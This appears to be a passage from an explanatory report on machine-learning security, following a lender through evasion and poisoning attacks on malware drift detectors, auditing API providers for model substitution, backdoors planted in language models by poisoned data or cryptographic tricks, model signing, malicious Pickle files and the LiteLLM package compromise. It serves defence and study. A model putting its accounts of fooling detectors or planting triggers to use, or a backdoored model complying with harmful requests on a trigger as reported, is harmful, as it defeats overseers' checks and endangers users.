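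Sethi and Kantardzic simulated an attack on four datasets, with 10,000 ordinary records followed by 10,000 in which the attacker exploited what earlier trials had revealed. MD3 failed to report the attack on any of them, and the hidden-model design detected it on all four. On a dataset of phishing websites, the average accuracies over the whole stream were:

- 68.9% for a classifier that never changed
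- 68.5% with MD3
- 90.1% or 91.3% with the hidden model, depending on how the defender divided the variables after retraining
- 93.8% for a system that received the correct answer for every record immediately

The hidden-model design needed correct answers for 2.5% to 4.2% of that stream, because it requested them only after flagging a possible attack.

The simulation favoured the defender in two ways. Half of the records in the stream were malicious, whereas a few crafted loan applications would make up a far smaller share. The attacker also didn't know that a hidden model existed. An attacker who did know, or who had seen real data from successful applicants, could imitate the other variables too. Sethi and Kantardzic acknowledge that if the defender divides the variables afresh after each attack, previously hidden variables start to influence decisions, and a persistent attacker could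 learn about them one round at a time. The lender would also have to make its loan decisions with only part of its information.

### Scoring one file at a time

The detectors described so far look for a change across many records. Security researchers have also developed detectors that score each record for drift. A malware analyst mainly needs to know which programs the classifier is likely to get wrong. Learning that this month's programs differ from last month's is less useful, because they almost always do.

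One such detector, CADE, uses an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses each file into a short list of numbers and then tries to reconstruct the file from them. During training, CADE also pulls files of the same class together in this compressed form and pushes malicious and benign files apart, which produces two clusters. It then scores a new file against each class by comparing the file's distance from the cluster's centre with the typical distance for that class's training files. The lower of the two scores is the file's drift score, so a file gets a high score only if it fits neither class.

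Transcendent, described in *Transcending Transcend* (Barbero, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2020), instead calculates a p-value for each class, which is the proportion of past examples in that class that are at least as unusual as the new file. The p-value for the predicted class is called credibility, and 1 minus the highest p-value for any other class is called confidence. Suppose the classifier calls a file benign, and the p-values are 0.32 for benign and 0.08 for malicious. Credibility is 0.32 and confidence is 0.92. If the p-values were 0.03 and 0.02, confidence would rise to 0.98, but credibility would fall to 0.03 because the file would resemble neither class.

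When a file's scores are too low, Transcendent rejects the classifier's prediction and puts the file aside for an expert. Barbero and colleagues tested it on five years of malware and benign apps and found that it outperformed earlier methods of rejecting unreliable predictions.

An aggregate test such as PSI produces one number for a whole batch, so a large volume of ordinary traffic can hide an attack. CADE and Transcendent score each file separately, so dilution alone doesn't hide a suspicious file, and the analyst can see which file to examine. But they need a classification task with labelled examples of every class, and somebody has to examine the files they select. An aggregate test needs only old and new data, which makes it much easier for a general monitoring platform to offer.

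Even with per-file scoring, an attacker can still try to make each file resemble a benign one. Barbero and colleagues' data included malware that its makers had changed over the years to avoid detection, but not to evade Transcendent specifically. The next experiment included an attacker who was trying to evade Transcendent.

### An attack on the classifier and the detector together

Yang, Lie and Papernot (2026) tested CADE and Transcendent alongside a malware classifier in *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection*. They knew of no earlier work that attacked malware drift detectors.

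In Yang and colleagues' experiment, the defender trains a classifier and a drift detector on older files and uses both on files from a later month. An analyst inspects the 500 files from that month that the detector scores as most drifted, and blocks any malware among them. A malicious file therefore succeeds only if the classifier calls it benign and it stays out of the top 500. The experiment used Windows programs from Bodmas and Android apps from the Androzoo collection. The later month contained 6,212 files in Bodmas and 4,103 in Androzoo, so the analyst inspected about 8% of the Bodmas files and 12% of the Androzoo files. Inspecting that many files takes a lot of expert work, and many companies would inspect a much smaller share.

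The attacker can't access the defender's models but knows 10% of the files in the training data. The attacker uses these files to build stand-in models and look for one set of changes that can be applied to any malicious file. The stand-in is either an ordinary classifier or an autoencoder like the one in CADE. To keep the malware working, the attacker may only increase feature values, for example by making a file larger. In Bodmas, just 17 of the 2,381 features were safe to change. Yang and colleagues ran each attack 30 times and averaged the results.

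Against the classifier alone, the attack worked very well, and larger changes generally helped, so the attacker had no reason to keep them small. With the stand-in classifier, success on Bodmas rose from about 78% at the lowest limit on the size of the changes to 98% at the next and 100% at the two highest. On Androzoo, it rose from 72% when the attacker could change 50 features to 99% with 500.

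With CADE, however, making already large changes even larger could lower the attacker's overall success on both datasets. The larger changes still moved files to the benign side of the classifier's boundary, but they also produced combinations of features unlike anything in the training data. The autoencoder placed these files far from the benign centre, so CADE ranked them among the most drifted. Success fell faster for attackers who used the stand-in classifier than for those who used a stand-in autoencoder, because only the stand-in autoencoder had guided the changes towards the benign centre.

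The lender's model offers a rough comparison. An applicant who overstates their income is more likely to be approved, and the model's confidence may rise with the stated income. But an income of $50 million would be unlike any real customer's. A detector that measures distance from the typical approved applicant would flag it, while one that measures only how far the applicant exceeds the approval threshold would not.

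Transcendent was closer to the second kind in this experiment. It measured how well a file fitted its predicted class by the file's distance from a decision boundary, and a greater distance on the benign side counted as a better fit. Large changes based on the stand-in classifier pushed files further from the boundary, so they worked better against Transcendent than against CADE.

The results also depended on which model supplied Transcendent with its compressed version of each file. When Yang and colleagues used an ordinary classifier instead of an autoencoder, evasion on Bodmas became much easier. An ordinary classifier isn't trained to keep malicious and benign files far apart, so the attacker had a shorter distance to cover. Transcendent could therefore give a company much weaker or stronger protection depending on the model used with it, which can't be identified from the name "Transcendent"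 alone.

Yang and colleagues also tried poisoning, in which the attacker slips files into the defender's retraining data. The attacker added the same set of changes to harmless files, which analysts correctly labelled benign, so that the retrained models would learn to associate those changes with benign software. This creates a backdoor that can let malware with the same changes pass as benign.

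The classifier alone was again easy to fool. On Bodmas, with the stand-in classifier and the highest limit on changes, the attack was completely successful both with 100 poisoned files and with none. At the lowest limit, 1,000 poisoned files raised the success rate from about 78% to 86%.

Adding more poisoned files sometimes lowered the attacker's overall success against detectors built on autoencoders. An autoencoder has to reconstruct each file accurately, so it must keep different files apart in compressed form. Room near the benign centre is limited, and as poisoned files accumulated, the autoencoder moved files with the attacker's changes further out. In one Bodmas setting, their average distance from the centre rose from 1.15 with 100 poisoned files to 2.33 with 1,000. The effect was strongest in a smaller autoencoder, which had less room, and a larger one showed no such increase in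 the comparable test. The defender would be relying on a side effect of the network's size that nobody had designed as a protection.

In their poisoning test, Yang and colleagues also made the severe assumption that every file added for retraining came from the attacker. They did this to isolate the effect of poisoning. In practice, genuine new files would be mixed in, and the result could differ.

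### What the attacker has to pay

A drift detector can make an attack harder. Yang and colleagues' attacker could make the largest possible changes to the malware when facing only the classifier. Once CADE was added, the attacker also had to choose a suitable size of change and a suitable stand-in model, and a bad choice could send the malware to an analyst. Hiding malicious files among many ordinary ones is also no longer enough, because CADE scores each file separately.

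These results do not guarantee protection. The attacks on CADE were less successful when the attacker's changes were too large, so the obvious response is to make smaller ones. The attacker in this experiment also got no feedback from the defender, whereas one who could submit trial files and see which ones the company blocked might find the right size after a few attempts. Keeping details of the detector secret or limiting trial submissions would slow this down, but neither measure is part of the detector.

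Training a model to resist known attacks may not protect it from others. *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (2026) tested malware classifiers that adapt to drift against two attacks, MalGuise and PGD. PGD makes many small changes guided by the model's own calculations. Defences built against PGD gave no protection against MalGuise, and those built against MalGuise left the classifier fully vulnerable to PGD. These were classifiers rather than drift detectors, but Xu and colleagues' uneven results with hardened two-sample tests suggest that drift detectors may have the same weakness.

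For a company with a monitoring platform, per-record scoring is probably the more useful addition. The lender could add it to Model Monitor as custom code and send the most unusual applications to a fraud specialist. The model would already have answered those applications by the time the specialist saw them. The lender could hold back a loan payment until the specialist had reviewed the application, but it could not take back an answer that had already given an attacker what they wanted.

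## Detecting a replaced or altered model

An intruder who gets into the lender's servers can skip the crafted applications and replace the loan model with one that approves whomever they choose. Models can also change without an attack, as when an engineer deploys the wrong version or the company that hosts the lender's customer-service assistant switches to a cheaper model without notice.

The lender can look for a change in a model's answers or in its files. It stores the loan model's files, so it can check both. The assistant runs on another company's computers, so the lender can check only its answers.

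### Comparing answers with a trusted copy

Replaying stored applications, suggested earlier for investigating a break-in, can also be a routine check on the loan model. The model always gives the same application the same score, so if the live endpoint's score differs from that of a copy of the approved model by more than a rounding error, something has changed.

Language models are harder to compare. They usually choose each token (a word or part of a word) partly at random, so the same question gets different answers. Turning off the randomness doesn't solve the problem. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 100 questions, and the answers from commercial services never exactly matched those from the researchers' own copies of the same models. The researchers attribute the mismatches to small variations in how graphics chips calculate and to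 differences between providers' software.

An auditor can instead use a two-sample test, the kind of test that Xu and colleagues attacked with altered images. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, collect replies to the same prompts from the service and from a trusted copy. They then measure how far apart the two sets are with the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD:

MMD = E[k(p, p′)] + E[k(q, q′)] − 2E[k(p, q)]

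Here p and p′ are two replies from the trusted copy to the same prompt, q and q′ are two replies from the service, and E is an average. The function k counts the positions where two replies have the same token.

Suppose two replies from the trusted copy agree on average at 12 of 50 positions, two replies from the service at 14, and one reply from each at 10. The MMD is 12 + 14 − (2 × 10) = 6. If the service were running the same model, all three averages would be about equal and the MMD would be close to zero. Gao and colleagues drew both sets of replies from the trusted copy 1,000 times to find out how large a value chance alone produces.

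The test works with few samples because it counts partial agreement between replies. Counting only identical replies would require far more samples, since two 50-token replies are rarely the same even when one model produced both.

Gao and colleagues ran simulations with 25 prompts from Wikipedia, an average of 10 replies to each, and a limit of 50 tokens per reply. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, the test had a median power of 77.4% against quantization, which stores a model's numbers less precisely to save memory, and watermarking, which steers the choice of words so that software can recognise the text later. The test was much weaker when the only change was from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers. It always detected a swap for a different model, except between members of Meta's Llama family, where its power could fall to about 75%.

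The test also detected fine-tuning, which is further training on a small dataset, more than half the time after 42 training steps. It detected fine-tuning even when the new training data was code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia. An attacker who alters a model for one narrow purpose may therefore change its other answers enough for an auditor to notice.

In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial endpoints from nine providers that offered Llama models. They accepted either 32-bit or 16-bit versions as genuine and set the false-alarm rate at 1%. Eleven endpoints failed, while chance would account for less than one failure. Perplexity's endpoints failed every test, and its version of one small Llama model differed from Meta's original about as much as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo did. Percy Liang, one of the three researchers, co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints passed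 every test. The paper discloses this and states that no provider saw the results before publication.

A failed test doesn't show what the provider changed or why. Only two of the nine had disclosed any cost-saving measure that would alter the answers. But each audit cost less than $1, so the lender could test its assistant daily for less than $400 a year.

### When the provider expects an audit

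A provider can make a substitution harder to detect by using the cheaper model for only some requests. MMD is a squared distance, so if the substitute answers a share ρ of requests, the score falls to ρ² of its full value, or 4% at 20% substitution. When Cai and colleagues mixed in answers from quantized Llama models at that rate, the test flagged the mixture about as often as it would flag the genuine model.

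For smaller models, Cai and colleagues measured a power below 20% even when every answer came from the quantized version, much lower than Gao and colleagues found. They estimated chance variation by shuffling the samples, which Gao and colleagues warn can reduce power, but it's unclear whether this explains the whole gap. *API-TAIL* (2026), a more recent method for detecting substitution, concentrates on small values of ρ, at which a provider saves money while leaving most replies untouched.

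A provider can also recognise well-known test questions and send only those to the genuine model. The lender could make this harder by testing with past customers' questions, with personal details removed, and sending them from its normal account.

Some services return log probabilities, which show how likely the model considered each token and contain much more information than the text alone. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that requests a single token of output, averages its log probability over repeated requests and tests whether the average has changed over time. The method could detect a single step of fine-tuning at a thousandth of the cost of earlier methods. However, the provider decides whether to supply log probabilities, and in March 2025, Cai and colleagues found that four of 11 services did not.

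Chauvin and colleagues compare a service with its own earlier behavior, so the lender doesn't need a copy of the model. This is essential for proprietary models, whose files the provider doesn't release. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) considers the same problem for an ordinary customer, and counts new system prompts (the operator's standing instructions to the model) among the changes worth detecting. Such methods can't detect a switch made before the lender recorded the baseline, because later measurements would be compared with the substitute.

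Honest providers also differ in how they run a model. They choose settings such as temperature, which controls how random the choice of tokens is, and usually don't document them. *API-TAIL* warns that an audit based on a single reference copy confuses these choices with substitution. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) measured how often its own audit raised an alarm when a change affected every request:

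| Change | Audits that raised an alarm |
|---|---|
| Small change in temperature | 8% |
| Large increase in temperature | 30% |
| Temperature set to zero | 60% |
| Change between minimum and high reasoning effort | 61% |
| Different underlying model | 78% |

The audit clearly distinguishes a substituted model from a small change in temperature. But a change in reasoning effort, which a provider could make openly to save money, set off the alarm almost as often as a substitution. The lender would have to ask the provider about an alarm before treating it as an incident.

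### Backdoors that no test input triggers

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger its maker chose. If one prompt in a million contained the trigger, the chance of it appearing in any of Gao and colleagues' 25 prompts would be about 0.0025%. The auditor could still notice side effects if the attacker planted the backdoor by fine-tuning an approved model. But if the backdoor was already present when the lender approved the model, the live version and the trusted copy both contain it, and comparing them shows no difference.

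Attackers may not need much access to plant a backdoor in a language model. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) examines how much poisoned text it takes. Researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities trained 72 models from scratch with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents among the training data. The models had between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens.

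One hundred poisoned documents weren't enough to plant a backdoor, but 250 were enough at every model size tested. The backdoored models wrote gibberish after the trigger and normal text without it. Seeing more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest models didn't protect the largest ones. For a 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text, so a random sample of that text would almost certainly contain none of them.

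Souly and colleagues also poisoned the data used to fine-tune Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a model trained to refuse harmful requests. The fine-tuned model complied with harmful requests only when they contained the trigger. It performed about as well on standard benchmarks as a model fine-tuned on clean data, so a monitor that tracked answer quality would have detected little difference.

The study leaves some doubt about how serious the threat is in practice. A backdoor that makes an assistant leak files might need more documents than one that makes it write gibberish, which is a simpler behaviour. Souly and colleagues didn't test whether backdoors planted during initial training survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a related experiment, further training on clean text gradually weakened the backdoor.

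An attacker who controls the training process can also plant a backdoor in the model. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim et al., 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that hires an outside company to train its loan model. The company returns an accurate model but keeps a secret key, which lets it get any application approved by altering it slightly, perhaps in the last digits of the requested amount.

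Goldwasser and colleagues call a backdoor undetectable if no efficient procedure can distinguish the backdoored model from an honestly trained one. "Efficient" here means that the procedure's running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. They prove two main results, which differ in what the bank can examine.

In the first case, the bank can send the model any inputs it likes but can't look inside. The theorem shows that an attacker can then plant an undetectable backdoor in a model produced by any training procedure, assuming only that one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to calculate but infeasible to reverse, and most of modern cryptography depends on them.

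The proof uses a digital signature. The attacker adds a component that treats one part of each input to the model as a message and another part as that message's signature. An ordinary application almost never contains a valid signature, so the model answers as usual. The attacker can use the secret key to calculate a valid signature and write it into an application, which makes the added component override the model's decision.

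Without the key, finding an input that triggers the backdoor would amount to forging a signature. The bank could own a clean copy of the original model and still be unable to find an input on which the two models differ. Seeing earlier applications that triggered the backdoor wouldn't help it construct a new one. But common digital signatures are several hundred bits long, so the attacker needs an input with room to hide one. A photograph or a long document has far more room than a short loan form.

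Someone who could look inside the model might notice the added component. The second theorem covers a bank that can inspect everything, including the training data, but it applies to a narrower type of model. This type calculates many cosines of randomly weighted sums of the inputs and then learns how to combine them:

h(x) = sign of Σ wᵢ cos(2π(gᵢ · x + bᵢ))

An honest trainer draws the weights gᵢ at random and learns only the wᵢ. The attacker draws the gᵢ from a special distribution that looks random but has a hidden pattern. When the attacker adds the secret key to an input, every cosine shifts by about half a cycle and changes sign, which reverses the decision. Telling the special weights from random ones would require solving lattice problems that cryptographers believe are hard even for quantum computers. The bank could verify that the company had used the agreed training program and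 data and still miss the tampering, because the attacker changes only the random numbers.

Anyone who learns the key to this backdoor from one triggered application can use it on others. Goldwasser and colleagues proved the result only for simple networks with one hidden layer, whose random weights stay fixed during training. Training a large language model adjusts all its weights, and it is unknown whether such a backdoor would survive that. The theorem therefore shows that no inspection method can work for every model, but not that backdoors in today's assistants are impossible to find.

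Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, identifies a limit on attackers who, like Souly and colleagues', can influence a model only through poisoned examples. To plant a backdoor this way, the attacker has to teach the model to recognise the trigger. A defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used could run the same training and learn to recognise it too, so the attacker can't escape detection by choosing a trigger too complex for the defender to learn. His experiments on four language models agreed with the theory. The limit doesn't affect Goldwasser and colleagues' results, because their attacker writes the backdoor into the model directly or through its random numbers.

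In Kaneko's work, the defender needs full access to the model and a set of inputs known to contain the trigger. A lender usually has no such inputs until someone has used the backdoor.

### Hashing and signing the files

If an intruder installs a model with a signature-based backdoor, the model could pass every test of its answers, but its file would have a different hash from the original. The lender needs a trustworthy record of the correct hash, such as a signed list from the model's publisher.

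The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, released a standard for such lists called OpenSSF Model Signing in June 2025. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe a process with three steps:

1. The publisher's software calculates a hash of every file in the model and lists the hashes in a manifest.
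2. It signs the manifest with the publisher's private key and saves the result in a separate signature file, so the model's own files don't change.
3. The lender's software checks the signature with the matching public key, recalculates the hashes from the files it received, and compares them with the manifest.

A model is usually a folder of files containing the weights (its learned numbers) and sometimes configuration settings and a tokenizer, which splits text into tokens. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from the industry's Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), recommends signing one manifest for the whole collection because separate signatures can become inconsistent. Large models can exceed 100 gigabytes, so software may hash several files, or portions of one file, at the same time. It can also combine the hashes into one root hash that identifies the entire model.

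The standard lets a company sign with a plain pair of keys, a certificate it issued itself, or its existing system for managing certificates. All three require someone to keep a private key secret for as long as it is in use.

Sigstore, an open-source signing project, can avoid this. According to Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*, the developer or training program logs in through an account provider such as Google or GitHub, then receives a certificate valid just long enough to sign one model. Sigstore records the signature and certificate in a public log where entries can be added but not changed. If a rogue employee signs a model in the company's name, the entry is visible in the log, but someone at the company has to be watching for it.

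CoSAI recommends signing a model as early as possible, ideally at the end of training, because an insider could alter it between training and publication. The lender should verify the signature right after downloading the model and again just before the server loads it into memory. If the lender checked only after the download, an intruder could replace the file later and the check would not detect it.

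The result of a check can have an innocent or a hostile explanation:

| What the lender finds | Innocent explanation | Hostile explanation |
|---|---|---|
| No signature file | The publisher never signed the model | An intruder replaced the model and deleted the signature |
| A valid signature, but one file's hash differs | A download error or an unrecorded edit | Someone altered the file after signing |
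| Matching hashes, but an unfamiliar signer | Another company converted the model and signed its own version | An attacker altered the model and signed it again |
| Matching hashes and the expected signer, but not the approved version | An engineer deployed an old release | An intruder restored a version with a known weakness, or stole the publisher's signing account |

A re-signed model is the easiest to accept by mistake, because its signature is mathematically valid. Verification only helps if the lender specifies in advance who should have signed. The commands in Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), the software that implements the standard, therefore take the expected identity and account provider as inputs. A lender that uses a plain public key must get it from somewhere the intruder can't change. If the key is in the same folder as the model, the intruder can replace both.

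Models are also re-signed in normal use. If the lender fine-tunes a downloaded model, every changed file needs a new hash, and the publisher's signature no longer matches. CoSAI advises whoever makes the new version to sign it and include the information verified about the original. An investigator could then trace the lender's version back to its source.

### What a valid signature leaves open

Like a matching hash, a valid signature doesn't show that the file should have been approved. CoSAI states that signing doesn't guarantee a model's performance, fairness or robustness. If Souly and colleagues' 250 documents were in the training data, the publisher would unknowingly sign a model with a backdoor, and every later check would succeed. A signed file can also contain malicious code that runs when the server loads it.

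Signing also leaves gaps when it covers only some of a model's files. A language model often needs a template that arranges the system prompt and the user's question before the model receives them. According to *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026), many projects sign only the weights or the packaged program and treat templates as ordinary settings that anyone may edit. An attacker can then change the model's behaviour by editing the template, without touching a signed file. Signing the whole release and verifying it when the model runs would stop the attack the paper describes, but this is rare on public model-sharing sites.

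The lender may also convert the model before using it. Quantization, for example, changes the weights so that a large model fits on cheaper hardware. The publisher's signature covers the original files, so the lender can't use it to verify the converted ones. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026) is about this problem. The lender could convert the model itself in a controlled system, sign the result and keep a record linking the two versions.

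Verification is also optional in many systems. NVIDIA signs the models in its public catalogue, but *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) reports that checking the signatures at the serving end is still manual. Kubernetes, which is widely used to run programs across many servers, has an add-on that can check a model's signature before the program that uses the model starts, but an engineer has to install the add-on and label the programs it should cover.

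### Attesting the running server

Even if the lender verifies every file on disk, an intruder who controls the server could load a different file. With the hosted assistant, the lender can't verify any files.

Attestation can establish what a remote computer is running. It relies on a trusted execution environment, an area of a processor that other software on the machine can't read or alter. When a program starts there, the hardware hashes what it has loaded and signs the hash with a key protected by the chip. The lender can compare this hash with the one it expects for the approved model.

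NVIDIA's recent data-centre chips support such environments. Cai and colleagues tested one with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. When the server handled 64 requests at once, its total output fell by about 3% and the first token of each reply took 16% longer to arrive, which a busy provider could probably accept. With one request at a time, output fell by about 15%. By contrast, Gao and colleagues cite a purely cryptographic method that took 41 minutes to prove a single prediction by a small image model.

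The lender would have to trust the chip's manufacturer instead of the provider. It would also need published hashes for the model and the software that runs it, and the provider would have to take part. A provider of proprietary models could publish a hash without releasing the model. Customers could then detect a change, but they couldn't check what the model contained when the provider calculated the hash.

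### What a monitoring platform would have to record

SageMaker Model Monitor captures a model's inputs and outputs, which don't identify the model file that produced the outputs. A version name such as "loan-model-7" wouldn't reliably identify the file either, because an intruder can replace the file and keep the name. To detect a replacement, the platform would have to record a verified hash of the model file with each prediction.

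The program that loads the loan model would check the model's signature and calculate the root hash from the actual files just before loading them. It would send the platform the hash, the signer's identity and the time of the check, then attach the hash to every score the model returned. The platform would compare each hash with those of approved models and notify the security team of any that didn't match. A replaced model would trigger an alert on its first prediction, even if it scored ordinary applicants exactly as the original did.

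Storing a hash of the model with each prediction would require little computation or storage. The server calculates the hash once each time it loads the model. A typical hash is 32 bytes, so a million predictions a day would add about 32 megabytes of data daily.

The same record would also have to cover anything else that can change an answer. For the loan model, that might be the program that prepares an applicant's data. For an assistant the lender ran itself, it would include the template, the system prompt and the settings for temperature and reasoning effort. If a behavioural test then raised an alarm, an engineer could see at once whether someone had changed any of these.

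An intruder with full control of the server could keep sending the approved hash while running another model. The lender could reduce this risk by requiring an attestation signed by the hardware and by protecting the stored records from the server that sends them. The lender could also have a separate machine repeat the comparison with the approved copy at random times. The intruder's model would have to give the usual answers to all the test applications to evade this check.

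Sigstore's signing software can already send traces of its signing operations to observability tools through OpenTelemetry, a widely used open standard for telemetry. A monitoring platform could compare these traces with Sigstore's public log and report any signature that didn't come from the company's own training system.

For the hosted assistant, the platform could store the provider's attestation or, if there was none, the results of regular tests of the assistant's answers. If the lender later learned that a release contained a backdoor, it could search for that release's hash, find every conversation that release had handled, and look for the trigger in them. With only test results, the lender would have to estimate when the provider had started using that release.

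## Malicious model files and packages

A hash stored with every prediction would show the lender which model file produced a loan score, but some attacks finish before the model scores anyone. Code hidden in a model file can run when the server loads the file, and code in a software package can run when an engineer installs it. At that point, a drift monitor has no predictions to compare with its baseline.

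### Why loading a model can run code

After training, a program saves the model in a file that another computer can use to rebuild it. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes data-based file formats from code-based ones. A data-based format, such as Safetensors or GGUF, allows only data in a fixed layout, mainly the model's weights. A file in a code-based format contains instructions for rebuilding the model.

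Pickle, which comes with the Python programming language, is a widely used code-based format. Python loads a Pickle file by carrying out its instructions one at a time. Most instructions create objects or fill them with numbers, but some fetch a Python function and call it. Models with unusual components need this flexibility, but it also lets the file's maker call a function that runs commands on the computer, with the permissions of the program loading the model. On the lender's server, those permissions might include access to the applicant database.

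Safetensors prevents a model file from running code when it is loaded, because its loader only reads data. The model itself may still be untrustworthy, since a backdoor like the ones Souly and colleagues planted is in the weights, which Safetensors stores unchanged.

Pickle is still common. Qin and colleagues examined 10,023 popular repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026 on Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing models. They found Pickle-based models, including some from OpenAI, NVIDIA and IBM, in 9.3% of the repositories. *PickleFuzzer* (2026) cites an estimate that 80% of openly shared models used Pickle in 2023. The two figures cover different sets of models, but new models appear to use Pickle less often. Use of the older Pickle files was still growing in early 2025, when repositories with Pickle models had 2.1 billion downloads a month, up from 500 million two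 years earlier.

A company that needs Pickle can use a restricted loader, which calls only functions on an approved list. PyTorch, a popular framework for building models, includes one, but it also rejects some harmless models. *PickleBall* (2025) examined 1,426 repositories with Pickle models and found that 219, about 15%, contained models that PyTorch's restricted loader rejects. *PickleBall* proposes a loader with a separate approved list for each software library, but according to Qin and colleagues, that loader still failed to load 51 of 252 harmless models. An engineer who needs one of those models may turn the restriction off.

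### nullifAI: two files the scanner passed

In February 2025, the security company ReversingLabs described two models on Hugging Face that contained a reverse shell, a program that connects the victim's computer to the attacker's and waits for commands. Hugging Face checks uploads with PickleScan, which had not flagged either model as unsafe. ReversingLabs named the technique nullifAI.

The attacker compressed the model files with 7z instead of ZIP, PyTorch's usual format. This probably hid them from the scanner, but it also made the attack less practical, because PyTorch's standard loading function couldn't open the files and a victim would have had to unpack them first. ReversingLabs thought the models looked more like a test of the method than an attempt to imitate a popular model.

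The Pickle instructions inside were also broken, with an error soon after the malicious ones. To test the effect, ReversingLabs built a harmless Pickle file that wrote a short text file to disk, then inserted a faulty byte just before the end. PickleScan gave a security warning for the intact version. For the broken one, it reported an error but no dangerous function, because it checked that the whole file was valid before looking for threats. Python doesn't check the whole file first, so it wrote the text file before it reached the faulty byte and stopped.

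PickleScan could also miss malicious code in intact files because it relied on a list of dangerous functions. Researchers at Checkmarx, another security company, had already found functions that could run code but weren't on the list.

ReversingLabs reported the models on January 20. Hugging Face removed them within 24 hours and changed PickleScan to detect threats in broken files.

Suppose one of the lender's engineers had downloaded such a model, unpacked it and loaded it. The monitoring platform would have no record of the download, because engineers connect a model to the platform only when they deploy it. Loading the file would open the reverse shell and then fail, leaving no working model and so no predictions to monitor. If this happened on a production server, the platform might report that the endpoint had failed to start, which would look like a corrupted download. A more careful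 attacker could let the file finish loading, and the model would then give ordinary answers with no drift.

Malicious code can also interfere with checks for replaced models. Trail of Bits' *Fickling's new AI/ML pickle file scanner* (2025) reports that the company uploaded a malicious test file to Hugging Face and the site's scanners didn't detect it. The file could load a different model from the internet in place of the one it was supposed to contain. If the lender had approved that file, the file's hash would still match, but the server would be running the attacker's model. The lender could discover the substitution only from the model's answers or the server's connection to the internet.

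### The LiteLLM compromise

LiteLLM is an open-source Python package that lets an application call models from many providers in the same way. Companies often run it as a gateway for all their model requests, which makes it a convenient place to log prompts, costs and errors for a monitoring platform. The gateway also needs the company's access keys for each model provider. Users install the package 15 to 20 million times a week, according to the *Incident Report* (2026) from PyPI, the public site from which most Python users install packages.

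On March 24, 2026, attackers uploaded two malicious versions of LiteLLM to PyPI, probably after getting in through a compromised security tool. Datadog's *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026) traces the campaign to March 19, when attackers published a malicious release of Trivy, a scanner that developers use to find security flaws in their software. LiteLLM's build system ran Trivy without specifying a version. Dholakia and Jaff, who run the company behind LiteLLM, add in *Security Townhall Updates* (2026) that every step of the build shared one environment, which also held long-lived credentials for publishing new versions. They believe the malicious Trivy release read those credentials. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) also describes this route as suspected and still under investigation.

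The malicious versions, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, searched the computer for passwords, cloud credentials and other secrets, then encrypted what they found and sent it to the attackers. According to Datadog, both versions also installed a program that repeatedly checked the attackers' server for further instructions. If they found suitable Kubernetes credentials, they could spread to a company's other servers.

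The malicious code in LiteLLM 1.82.7 ran when a program loaded the gateway component, while the code in 1.82.8 ran whenever Python started. Python's installer is a Python program, so FutureSearch's *LiteLLM Hack* concludes that installing 1.82.8 was enough to run the code. In both versions, the code could run before the gateway handled any requests.

The table shows what a model monitoring platform would probably have recorded if the lender's customer-service assistant had used LiteLLM. The last column is an inference from the published accounts.

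| When | Event | Record on the monitoring platform |
|---|---|---|
| March 19 | Attackers publish a malicious Trivy release | None |
| March 19 to 24 | Trivy reads LiteLLM's publishing credentials | None, because this happens on another company's build system |
| March 24, from 10:39 UTC | Attackers upload the two versions to PyPI | None |
| Installation, or the next start of Python or the gateway | The code collects secrets and sends them out | No prompts or model calls, but possibly higher processor load |
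| Afterwards | Attackers use the stolen keys to call models directly | None, because the calls bypass the lender's gateway; they would appear on the provider's bill |

The table includes processor load because the attackers made a mistake. Their code in version 1.82.8 started a new copy of Python, which ran the code again and started another copy, until the computer ran out of resources. According to FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026), this crashed an engineer's machine and led to the attack's discovery. On a monitored server, the platform could have reported the surge, but the surge would have looked like a capacity problem. Without the mistake, the theft would have used little processing power.

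Accounts differ on how long the packages were available. LiteLLM says about 40 minutes, and FutureSearch counted 46,996 downloads in 46 minutes. PyPI reports more than 119,000 downloads over 2 hours and 32 minutes. PyPI's figures are probably the best, since it received the reports and removed the packages. It says the first report came 1 hour and 19 minutes after the upload, but according to the other two accounts, the packages were already gone by then. The number of victims is uncertain whichever download count is right, because an automated system can download the same package many times.

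The attack also puts the gateway's records in doubt. The code researchers found stole credentials, but any code running inside the gateway could also read customers' prompts or, as on a SageMaker endpoint, change records before the platform received them. A lender that had run version 1.82.7 would need to compare the gateway's logs with records the gateway couldn't alter, such as the model provider's request logs.

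### What file scanners catch

Scanning a model before loading it is the most direct defence against malicious files, but results vary widely between scanners. Ali and Case (2026), in *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do*, examined 145,000 models uploaded to three sharing sites in spring 2026. Using their own tool, ModelShield, they found 41 malicious models, all on Hugging Face. They then checked how many of these 41 models other scanners would detect. Qin and colleagues measured how often three of those scanners raised false alarms on harmless Pickle models.

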